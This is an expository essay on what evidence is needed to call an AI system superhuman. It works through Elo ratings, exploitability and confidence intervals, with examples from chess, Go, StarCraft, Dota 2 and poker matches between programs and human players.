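# What evidence should be needed before calling an AI system superhuman

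## What the word "superhuman" claims

People call an AI system superhuman when it does some task better than humans. The best-known cases come from board games. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo later became the first program to beat a top professional at Go. Researchers have since used the word for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, find breast cancer on mammograms and sit law exams.

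The evidence for calling a system superhuman is usually an average, such as a match score, a rating or a percentage of correct answers. Such averages are real evidence, but readers may take "superhuman" to mean more than an average can show. This problem became hard to ignore after researchers searched for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that no person can beat in ordinary play, and found simple strategies that still beat it.

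### What a claim has to fill in

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, rightly calls "super-human performance" a vague term. He lists four things it could mean: better than the average person, better than the average expert, better than any human, or better than the collective ability of humanity. These standards differ greatly, and almost any chess program meets the lowest one.

Tools make it even harder to choose which people to compare a system with, because a person with a computer is a stronger competitor than the same person without one. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that human performance therefore changes as tools improve. People could even match any machine by first building an equally good one and then using it. The paper therefore sets a fixed standard for systems that are superhuman at nearly everything. Such a system must reliably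 outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The numbers are arbitrary, but they make it clear which people the system must outperform and what those people may use.

The task needs the same care. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, did very well on the American bar exam. In Burden's view, this may make it superhuman at the exam ("whatever that is worth") but doesn't show that it can practise law. People who do well on the exam tend to have the other abilities a lawyer needs, but nobody has established that this is true of language models.

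Whether a system is superhuman also depends on the conditions of the comparison: how much time each side has, what equipment it has, and what it knows about the other side. A game program generally plays better when it can search longer before each move, so it has no single level of strength. The interface matters too. The image generator DALL-E 2 could produce better pictures than most people can draw, but many users could not write the prompts needed to get its best results.

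Finally, anyone who calls a system superhuman has to specify which opponents or inputs it faced. Burden imagines a version of Deep Blue that defeats a world champion but loses to an amateur, and asks whether it is good at chess. A list of champions it has beaten would not answer that question.

A complete claim that a system is superhuman specifies the task, which people the system outperforms, and under what conditions, including the opponents or inputs it faced. Few published claims specify all of these.

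### Three definitions and an objection

The strictest simple definition comes from a group at Google DeepMind. In *Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rank systems against adults who already have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of those adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system "outperforms 100% of humans". Their table gives that label to the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish and AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero. It places Deep Blue and AlphaGo one level lower, at Exceptional. They call these placements approximate. They also leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, and suggest that the answer should depend on the task. For a self-driving car, they would rather compare against a driver with modern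 safety aids than one without.

Two years later, a second paper from the same company set a different threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) classifies Deep Blue as an early case of superhuman performance, along with AlphaGo and Watson, the IBM system that beat two of the strongest *Jeopardy!* players in 2011. Morris and colleagues had put Watson at Competent, three levels below Superhuman, though they may have meant IBM's later products rather than the quiz machine. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe are co-authors on both papers. Since the word's meaning can differ this much between papers that share authors, readers should not assume much about what it means in a press release.

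For chess, Shah and colleagues rest their case on an expected win rate, which they derive from Elo ratings. An Elo rating is a number fitted to game results so that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d points, the player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or about 0.91. *Elo Uncovered* (2023), a paper on rating language models, expresses this as odds of 10 to 1. After each game, the rating changes by a fixed step times the difference between the actual and expected scores. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives 16 or 32 as the usual step. With a step of 32, a favourite who leads by 400 points gains about 3 points for a win and drops about 29 for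 a loss.

The best chess engine of 2024 had a rating of 3643. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014. Under the Elo formula, this 761-point gap gives the engine an expected score of 98.8% against him. That is much more informative than the word "superhuman" alone, because it specifies the person and the margin. But the score is a prediction, not a match result, and it assumes that the engine's rating, from a list for computers, is on the same scale as Carlsen's, from human tournaments. It also describes Carlsen playing ordinary chess, and doesn't cover how he might score after spending a year looking for positions that the engine misplays.

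Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, defines the term in a way that allows for such an opponent. He calls a general system that can play any two-player game in which both sides see everything superhuman if it meets three conditions. It must outperform a representative person in at least one game, the person must not outperform it in any game, and experts must not judge its play below average in any game. One player outperforms another if it has the higher expected payoff however many times they repeat the contest, with both players taking each side equally often.

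Ismail then proves that no system can meet this standard against a rational person who may read its source code and whose choices it cannot predict. His counterexample is the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to stop and collect or to continue and let the pot grow. Reasoning backwards from the last move implies that each player should stop at the first chance. In experiments with long versions of the game, people mostly continue, and earn more by doing so. A system that stops at once therefore does worse than ordinary people and fails the experts' test. If a system often continues, someone who has read its code can work out the most profitable moment to stop and come away with more than the system does. Ismail accepts that the proof fails without access to the code. Whether a system counts as superhuman on this definition can therefore depend on what its opponent is allowed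 to know, a condition that people hardly ever state when they call a system superhuman.

Some researchers would drop the human comparison altogether. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that Magnus Carlsen is not good at chess by any objective measure. They point out that it is no longer difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does, and say he looks brilliant because other people are worse. They conclude that a human baseline mostly reflects human limits, and propose judging a system by how fast it learns new tasks.

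The point about chess seems right, but the proposal still depends on comparison with humans. Its target is a system that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and somebody has to check that it exceeds them. A hospital deciding whether a program should read its scans also needs to know how the program compares with its radiologists, however poor both may be by some absolute standard. The Carlsen example does show that a program can beat every living person and still be far from perfect play, and measuring that distance requires different concepts.

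### Average case, worst case and exploitability

Suppose s(x) is a system's expected score against opponent x (or on input x), and p(x) is how often x occurs. Average-case performance is the sum of p(x) · s(x) over all x. Burden observes that most AI evaluation measures this, using a benchmark to represent the full range of inputs. Worst-case performance is the smallest s(x), which is the system's expected score against its hardest opponent or on its hardest input.

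The average depends on the frequency p(x) of each opponent x, but the worst case does not. An opponent that never appears in testing has p(x) = 0, so it cannot lower the average, however badly the system would do against it.

Game theory has precise terms for the worst case. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines them for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The best response to a strategy is the strategy that scores highest against it. The value of the game is the score a player can expect when both sides play perfectly. A strategy's exploitability is how much more than that value a best response scores against it. When a program has to play both seats, the paper averages this gap over the two. A strategy with zero exploitability may not win much, but no opponent can expect to gain from knowing exactly how it plays.

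This measure is meant to avoid a problem with testing against fixed opponents. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) says such tests can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' quirks but remain vulnerable themselves.

### A worked example

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to compute all of this by hand. Rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock, so the game is non-transitive. Two equal choices draw.

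Take a player who always chooses rock, and a pool of opponents who choose scissors 60% of the time, rock 30% and paper 10%. The rock player scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.75. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of 400 × log10(0.75/0.25), or about 191 points, over the pool. No other strategy does better against these opponents, but the rock player still loses every game in which the opponent chooses paper.

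A player who picks each option at random with equal probability wins a third of the games, draws a third and loses a third against any opponent, for an expected score of 0.5. Perfect play by both sides also gives 0.5, so the random player's exploitability is zero.

| Strategy | Score against the pool | Elo difference from the pool | Score against a best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
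| Always rock | 0.75 | +191 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always scissors | 0.40 | −70 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always paper | 0.35 | −108 | 0 | 0.5 |

Always-rock has the highest rating and always-paper has the lowest, 298 points behind. From those two ratings, the formula predicts that rock will score about 0.85 against paper, but the true score is 0.

The rating also depends on which opponents are in the pool. If the shares of scissors and paper are swapped, the same rock player scores 0.25 and falls 191 points below the pool. More generally, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that whenever single numbers cannot reproduce the true odds between all pairs of players, at least two ways of arranging the matches lead to different final ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues describe how an organiser could abuse this to raise a player's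 rating, by entering many copies of an opponent whom that player beats.

Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in published results for Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another in 70% of games, the second version beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. In two of the three pairings, the program with the higher Elo rating lost most of the games.

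The example also shows that "outperforms 100% of humans" is ambiguous. In a game, the phrase could mean a higher average than every person achieves against a common field, or a winning record against each person. Always-rock has the best average available in its pool, but it loses to a tenth of the choices it meets. It would fail Ismail's conditions, if they were applied to this game, because paper outperforms it. The random player would fail them too, since it only breaks even on average against any opponent.

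Exploitability, whether low or high, is therefore not a reliable measure of skill. Timbers and colleagues illustrate this with two chess programs. One is strong but loses to a single clever line of play, and the other resigns every game. A best response beats both every time, so both have the maximum exploitability, although the first is clearly the better chess player. Timbers and colleagues suggest telling such programs apart by how much training an attacker needs before it learns to win.

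## Matches, ratings and handicaps

The most direct way to test whether a program outperforms people is to have it play one of the best players. In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5, with two wins, one loss and three draws. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016. A later version beat Ke Jie, then the world number one, 3–0 in May 2017. ELF OpenGo, which Facebook built by following the published method behind AlphaZero, played more games, winning all 20 against four top Korean professionals in 2018.

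Match results can be interpreted without a formula or grader because a named person played under known rules and lost. The Korea Baduk Association awarded AlphaGo an honorary 9-dan, the highest Go rank, for its four wins over Lee Sedol, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. But people also use a match result to predict the next match, and five games are weak evidence for that.

### How much a short match can show

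Suppose a program wins each game with the same probability p, whatever happened in the other games. A 95% confidence interval is the range of values of p that the match result does not rule out. For AlphaGo's four wins in five, the lower end is the p at which four or more wins would happen only 2.5% of the time:

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.28.

The upper end is the p at which four or fewer wins would happen only 2.5% of the time:

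1 − p⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.99.

If the program wins all n games, the interval runs up to 100% and its lower end solves pⁿ = 0.025.

| Match | Games won | 95% interval for the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue v Kasparov, without the draws | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
| AlphaGo v Lee Sedol | 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% |
| AlphaGo v Ke Jie | 3 of 3 | at least 29% |
| ELF OpenGo v four professionals | 20 of 20 | at least 83% |

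Only the last of these shows, from the games alone, that the program was stronger. If AlphaGo and Lee had been equal, AlphaGo would still have won at least four games out of five 19% of the time. Deep Blue's result is even weaker evidence, because an equal player would win at least two of three decisive games half the time. Kasparov had also beaten an earlier version of the machine 4–2 in 1996. IBM retired Deep Blue after the 1997 match, so nobody could collect more games.

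Few people today doubt that AlphaGo was much stronger than Ke Jie, but they have more to go on than the three games the two played. Before the match, AlphaGo had won 60 fast online games in a row against professionals, which by the same calculation puts its win rate in those games at 94% or more. Many spectators still gave Ke a chance. In *Go Lives*, an August 2026 interview with Frank Lantz, the American Go teacher Nate Morse said he doesn't think Ke could have won a single game.

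The calculation also assumes that p stays the same from game to game, but people who are losing try to change it. Lee won his one game after three defeats. *Korean player beats AlphaGo* (Fortune, 2016) reports that DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis then said the loss would help his team find weaknesses to fix. So both the opponent and the program's developers may learn between games. If an opponent discovers a way of winning that works every time, the interval computed from the earlier games no longer applies to later ones.

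Longer matches narrow the range of plausible rating gaps. In *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*, Lichess describes a match between Tang, a grandmaster, and an early version of Leela, an open-source chess engine. Tang won one game, drew six and lost 37, for 4 points out of 44. Leela's 40 points correspond to a lead of 400 Elo points, though allowing for chance, the lead could be anywhere from about 290 to 640. This estimate is useful, but it applies only to an early Leela moving very fast on one ordinary graphics card. Lichess reckoned that the engine would have avoided one of its blunders with a quarter of a second to calculate.

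### From engine ratings to human ratings

Hardly anyone now arranges serious even matches between grandmasters and the best chess engines. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2, and engines have improved greatly since. Claims about today's engines therefore rest on ratings. Shah and colleagues give the best engine an expected score of 98.8% against Carlsen at his peak, a figure that comes entirely from the 761-point gap between the engine's rating and his.

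The two ratings are hard to compare because they come from different pools of players. An engine list rates engines by their games against each other. If every engine on the list gained 200 points, the predicted results of games between engines would stay the same, but the predicted result against Carlsen would change. Only games between engines and rated people can establish how the list's ratings correspond to human ratings. There are few such games, and most of them involve engines far weaker than the current ones. Newer engines are connected to those games only through a chain of results against older engines, and any error in the chain carries forward.

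If the engine list sits 200 points too high, the engine's expected score against Carlsen falls from 98.8% to 96.2%, and if it sits 400 points too high, the score falls to 88.9%. Carlsen would therefore be expected to lose heavily even if the list had quite a large error, but even a small error would change the digit after the decimal point. Checking the 98.8% figure directly would take at least 306 games, because an engine would have to win that many in a row before the 95% interval excluded every win rate below 98.8%.

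The calculation depends most on the assumption that strength is a single number, which is false of rock-paper-scissors and may be false of chess. The formula gives the same expected score against every opponent rated 2882, however that opponent plays. An expected score of 98.8% against Carlsen means that he would draw only about one game in 40 if he never won. He might draw more often if he gave up on winning and played every game for a draw. Ratings can't show whether he would, because they contain no information about how he would play for a draw.

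I expect the prediction to be roughly right for ordinary chess, more because people now do so badly against engines, including at large handicaps, than because of the formula.

### Changing the conditions

DeepMind's AlphaStar shows how much a result can depend on the terms of play. In December 2018 it beat two professional StarCraft II players 5–0 each. Ten wins out of ten put the win rate at 69% or more. But AlphaStar could see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around it. It issued commands more slowly on average than a professional, but in battles it produced bursts of accurate commands that no person could match. DeepMind then trained a version that also had to move a camera, and one of the two professionals, Grzegorz Komincz, beat it in a live game in January 2019. That version had also had less training, so the camera may not fully explain the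 loss.

Later that year DeepMind entered AlphaStar on the public ladder with a camera view and a stricter limit on its speed. It finished above 99.8% of ranked players, which is excellent but weaker than a reader would expect from the 10–0 score alone. The result isn't superhuman in the sense of outperforming everyone.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 at Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. With so many games, the 95% interval is narrow, from about 99.2% to 99.6%. But 29 teams beat it a total of 42 times, and some of them found ways to win that they could repeat. For games against those teams, the 99.4% average was a very poor forecast. If they had published their methods and other teams had copied them, the average would have dropped without any change to the program.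 The games also used only 17 of Dota 2's more than 100 playable characters, so the result doesn't cover the full game.

### Handicaps and the size of a lead

When one side wins nearly every game, a match without a handicap shows only that its lead is large. A handicap gives the weaker side a head start, and the head start that brings the score close to 50% measures the lead. Close matches also give a more precise estimate of the rating gap from the same number of games. Ignoring draws, the precision depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of games one side wins. This is 0.25 when the sides win equally often and about 0.012 when one side wins 98.8% of games, so the second match needs about 21 times as many games to measure the gap equally well.

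Go has a convenient handicap system in which the weaker player takes Black and places extra stones before White's first move. With two stones, White in effect passes after Black's first move. White also gets only half a point for moving second, instead of the usual 7.5 or so. Morse puts Black's total advantage at about 18 points.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul. He had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026). The organisers also stopped it from calculating while Shin was thinking, as the newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). At the start of the second and third games, the engine estimated that Shin led by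 18.5 points and had a 99% chance of winning.

| Game | Date | Moves | Result | Shin's final margin minus 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned | n/a |
| 2 | 19 July | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 points | −14 |
| 3 | 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points | −7 |

In the first game, KataGo opened with a strange move, which Shin took as a sign that the program was choosing moves to trick him. According to Morse, he played too defensively, then overcorrected and started a fight in the centre. His estimated chance of winning was 99% at the start, began to fall after move 70, and was below 50% by move 102.

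Shin changed his approach in the second game by steering the lower right corner into a standard sequence that ran to move 53 and filled almost a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse says that Shin had memorised the correct answers from KataGo. By move 160, Shin's lead was down to 6 points. He then cut off a group of White stones, which raised the lead to 8 but made the position more complicated. His estimated chance of winning fell as low as 89% before he found the right moves.

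The third game was calmer. Shin avoided fights, built a large area of influence from the top of the board into the centre, and turned it into territory. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the news site 观察者网, says he had the game under control early. *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026) gives its length as 221 moves.

### Why Shin's win fits with a much stronger KataGo

Shin's head start mostly explains his wins. The last column of the table shows that he gave up 14 points of it in the second game and 7 in the third. If he had given up as many points from an even start, he would have lost both games. He had also lost to programs before. ELF OpenGo beat him and three other professionals in 2018. At 18 he lost to HanDol, a Korean program, and told reporters that his generation would find it difficult to win however hard they worked, according to Aju News.

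The 14 and 7 points are not an exact measure of what would happen in an even game. A player who is well ahead can give away a few points to make the position safer, so some of the loss was probably deliberate. But he can also decline fights that he would need to win in an even game. Morse remarks that the third game would have been close even if Shin had only had the first move, with no compensation for White, but immediately adds that he doesn't believe it.

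Shin's win with only two stones was surprising. Tencent's program FineArt regularly gives professionals two stones in online games, and Morse estimates that it wins about 90% of them. If Shin's chance had been 10% in each game, he would have won at least two of three only 2.8% of the time. He may have been quite lucky, but there are good reasons to think his chances were better than 10%. The online games are casual and allow a minute per move, while Shin had five hours, a large prize to play for and time to prepare.

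KataGo's settings may also have helped Shin. It has a mode for handicap games, which its developers trained by playing copies that search more against copies that search less. The copy with more search learns aggressive moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer badly. Morse says that the organisers turned some of these features down for the match, though the odd opening move in the first game made him suspect that the mode was on. The sponsors plan to make KataGo stronger next year, perhaps by turning on the handicap mode and letting it search during Shin's turns. Shin also hopes to play at a greater disadvantage next time, according to *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"* (2026) in the Korean daily 이데일리.

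KataGo's 99% estimate describes a game between two players of roughly its own strength, because KataGo learns to estimate winning chances from games against itself. Professionals who start with about the same advantage against FineArt win one game in ten. The gap between 99% and 10% roughly indicates how much better the programs play than professionals.

After three games, Shin's true win rate at two stones could be anywhere between 9% and 99%. The match is good evidence that KataGo's lead over him, with these settings and time limits, isn't vastly more than two stones, but it doesn't show whether the lead is one and a half stones or three. The result also means little unless the handicap is reported with it. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leaves the handicap out of its headline, which makes a narrow and interesting result sound like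 the end of computer superiority at Go.

### Chess without a knight

In chess, the stronger side gives odds by starting without one of its pieces. For a long time, a missing knight was too large a handicap for engines playing grandmasters. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, David Smerdon describes beating the engine Komodo convincingly, despite losing the first game after an early blunder. Komodo's successor, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 over three knight-odds matches with grandmasters, a score of 33%.

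Leela's developers did much better after they trained a separate network for games at odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that this network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses in an unofficial 18-game match, played with 15 minutes a side plus 10 seconds a move. It scored 83% from a starting position in which an equally strong opponent would beat it almost every time.

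The next opponent, Awonder Liang, was stronger. His rating of 2687 made him the highest-rated player on record to accept knight odds from an engine, according to the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. He won one game, drew seven and lost six. The time limits made a large difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Liang won none, drew four and lost six of the ten games at three minutes plus two seconds a move, a score of 20%. He therefore won one and drew three of the other four, a score of 62.5%. Four games are very few, but the developers also concluded that even strong players need more time to compete at these odds.

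With a bigger handicap, an engine can get a rating by playing ordinary human opponents. When the developers introduced a version of Leela that starts without a rook, they expected it to perform at about 2300 to 2500 on the international chess federation's scale, the level of a strong master, as they explain in *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. This approach avoids the long chain of engine games behind a figure like 3643, because the opponents are people who already have ratings. But the rating is for Leela without a rook, so someone still has to estimate how many points the rook is worth to get a rating for the full engine.

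Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a report on a December 2025 tournament, gives an idea of how well people have to play to use such an advantage. It lists the players' accuracy, a score out of 100 that the website Lichess calculates by comparing their moves with an engine's. Nobody who started a rook ahead won with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponents missed something or ran short of time.

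Newer challenges use more games. In March 2026 the developers offered $300 to the first titled player with an established blitz rating above 2500 who could make a plus score over 30 consecutive games against a version that gives up its queen for a knight (*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026). Thirty games are a clear improvement on three, but a bare majority of 16 wins would still be consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 34% to 72%.

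These results measure skill at giving odds. An engine that gives odds has to set problems for a weaker opponent and avoid simplifying the position, even if that means choosing moves that a perfect opponent could punish. Leela's special network greatly improved its results at knight odds, but those results are not evidence that it would do better in an even game against another engine. People's skill at odds games may also differ from their skill at even games. In a forum exchange with Larry Kaufman (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Uri Blass suggests that a player rated 2600 might do better than Carlsen in very fast games with an extra queen against Leela. If he is right, the size of an engine's lead depends on the game used to measure it.

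## Poker and the measurement of exploitability

A match shows how a program does against the people who agreed to play it. To find out how it would do against its hardest possible opponent, researchers must compute the best response to its strategy. Chess and Go are far too large for anyone to do this exactly, but heads-up (two-player) limit Texas hold'em is small enough. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt face up in stages. Over four rounds of betting, players can fold (give up the hand), call (match the other player's bet) or raise by a fixed amount. A player can face about 3 × 10¹⁴ different decisions, few enough for a computer to work through them all and calculate how much a best response would win.

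Poker also measures performance in more useful units than chess, because the size of a win or loss counts as well as the result. Researchers count winnings in milli-big-blinds per game (mbb/g), where a "game" is a single hand and a milli-big-blind is a thousandth of the big blind. The big blind is a bet that one player must make before the deal, and the other player must bet half as much. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb in one seat and 500 in the other, or 750 mbb/g on average. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that professionals regard 50 mbb/g as a sizable win rate.

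### Why an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average

A strategy with zero exploitability belongs to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy doesn't lose on average to any opponent.

Suppose that when both players follow the equilibrium, the dealer expects to win v per hand and the other player expects −v. If the other player switches strategies, she still can't expect more than −v, because no player can gain by switching away from an equilibrium alone. The dealer wins whatever she loses, so the dealer still expects at least v. By the same reasoning, an equilibrium player in the other seat expects at least −v. The players swap seats after every hand, so over two hands the equilibrium player expects at least v − v = 0.

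This holds even if the opponent has read the whole strategy. Ismail's proof about opponents who read a system's code doesn't apply to heads-up poker, because it used a game where both players can gain at once.

The guarantee does not specify how much the equilibrium player will win. In rock-paper-scissors she only breaks even, whatever her opponent does. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, point out that in more complex games it can be hard to break even against an equilibrium. An opponent who makes mistakes, such as folding hands that are worth a call, loses money to a player who is not trying to exploit those mistakes.

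### How counterfactual regret minimization finds one

Most strong poker programs compute their strategies with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which a program plays against a copy of itself. The regret for an action is how much more a player would have earned by choosing it in the past. Suppose someone plays rock against paper and scores 0. Paper would have scored 0.5 and scissors 1, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 0.5 for paper and 1 for scissors. In the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their regrets, playing paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds of the time.

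CFR does this at every decision in the game:

1. Both copies start by choosing their actions at random.
2. At each decision, the algorithm calculates what every available action would earn against the other copy's current strategy, and compares it with what the current mix of actions earns.
3. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, giving more weight to situations that the cards and the other copy's choices are more likely to produce.
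4. In the next round, each copy chooses actions in proportion to their totals and ignores any action whose total is negative.
5. After many rounds, the algorithm averages the strategies that each copy has used.

The regrets are "counterfactual" because the algorithm also evaluates actions that a copy didn't take, in situations that it may never have reached.

The average strategies approach an equilibrium because each copy's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Suppose that after T rounds neither copy could have earned more than ε extra per hand by playing any single strategy throughout. A best response to the second copy's average strategy then earns at most ε more than the first copy did, and a best response to the first copy's average strategy earns at most ε more than the second copy did. The two copies' earnings sum to zero, so the two best responses together earn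 at most 2ε, and exploitability, averaged over the two seats, is at most ε. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

### Cepheus and a lifetime of poker

In 2015 a group at the University of Alberta announced that its program Cepheus had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives an extended account. The group used CFR+, a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimization that resets negative regret totals to zero so that an action is tried again as soon as it proves useful. The computation ran on 200 machines for 68.5 days and completed 1,579 rounds. The group then calculated the best response to the resulting strategy and found that it would win 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g).

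To decide whether that was small enough, they imagined someone who plays the best response without a mistake, 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That comes to about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, or 5,000 mbb, so the average over a lifetime still varies by luck. At the 95% level, the smallest edge that such a player could reliably detect is

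1.64 × 5,000 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 1 mbb/g.

Cepheus is just below this threshold. Even the opponent best able to exploit it would have about a 1 in 20 chance of being behind after a lifetime of play.

No match could have established this. The same group measured the exploitability of its older programs, then had each play Cepheus for two million hands. The programs played each deal twice, switching seats the second time, to reduce the effect of luck.

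| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus | 1 | n/a |

Polaris narrowly beat professionals in a 2008 match, yet a best response would have beaten it by 235 mbb/g, almost five times what a professional considers a good win rate. Nobody could calculate that figure until 2011, when researchers found a quick way to compute best responses in this game. Hyperborean 2009 shows even more clearly that good results don't rule out exploitability. It did better against Cepheus than earlier programs did but was much more exploitable, because its developers had solved the game in separate pieces that did not fit together properly.

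The 0.986 figure means that no person can expect to win more than about 1 mbb/g from Cepheus, but it doesn't measure how much Cepheus wins from people. The group put the program on a website, where it won 170 mbb/g from visitors over about 3.6 million hands. The group also ranked the regular players using half of each player's hands and measured their results on the other half. Cepheus won 87 mbb/g from the top fifth. The visitors were anonymous and not necessarily specialists, so the best limit players may well come closer to breaking even.

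### Removing luck from no-limit matches

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of the chips they have left, so the two-player game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points and nobody can compute an exact best response. Developers have to rely on matches instead, and these need many hands because luck affects the results so much. In 2015 four professionals beat the program Claudico by 91 mbb/g over 80,000 hands. Professionals consider that a huge margin, but *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

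AIVAT corrects each result for luck in three ways. One correction is for the cards. If a program gets a hand worth 2 big blinds more than an average hand, AIVAT subtracts 2 big blinds from its result.

AIVAT makes a similar correction for the program's own random choices. Suppose a program bluffs a fifth of the time in some situation, where bluffing is worth 3 big blinds and not bluffing is worth 0.5. The average is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 big blind, so AIVAT subtracts 2 when the program bluffs and adds 0.5 when it doesn't. Over many hands, these corrections cancel out.

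The last correction relies on the opponent not seeing the program's private cards. The opponent would have acted the same way if the program had made the same bets with other cards, so AIVAT can average the result over all the hands the program might have held, weighted by how likely the program was to bet that way with each.

These corrections rely on estimates of what each situation is worth, which may be wrong. Burch and colleagues proved that the corrections still average zero if the estimates are fixed in advance, so poor estimates remove less luck but do not favour either side. AIVAT also needs the exact probabilities with which at least one player acts. Researchers have these for the program but not for people, so the luck in people's own choices remains.

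Burch and colleagues found that AIVAT can reduce the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a later test on a million hands that a simple no-limit program played against itself. AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 68%, which also reduces the number of hands needed to about a tenth.

The reduction in hands needed was even larger for DeepStack, the Alberta group's no-limit program. In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played it for a total of 44,852 hands. DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/g before the corrections and 486 ± 40 after them (95% confidence intervals). Given those intervals, measuring a win rate to within 50 mbb/g takes about 870,000 hands without AIVAT and 29,000 with it. One professional, Martin Sturc, won 515 mbb/g over 3,000 hands, but after the corrections Moravčík and colleagues estimated that DeepStack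 had outplayed him by 70 ± 119 mbb/g.

### What the no-limit matches established

| Match | Opponents | Hands | Program's margin (mbb/g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 486 | 446 to 526 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 heads-up specialists | 120,000 | 147 | about 70 to 225 |
| Pluribus with five people, 2019 | 13 professionals | 10,000 | 48 | −1 to 97 |
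| Five copies of Pluribus with one person, 2019 | 2 professionals | 10,000 | 32 | 3 to 61 |

DeepStack has the largest margin and a narrow interval, but its opponents were the weakest at this form of the game. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built the rival program Libratus, note that the players did not specialise in two-player no-limit poker. Only 11 of the 33 finished the 3,000 hands the organisers asked for, and DeepStack beat all but Sturc of those 11 by a statistically significant margin. Prizes went only to the top three, so most of the players had little to gain from careful play once they fell behind.

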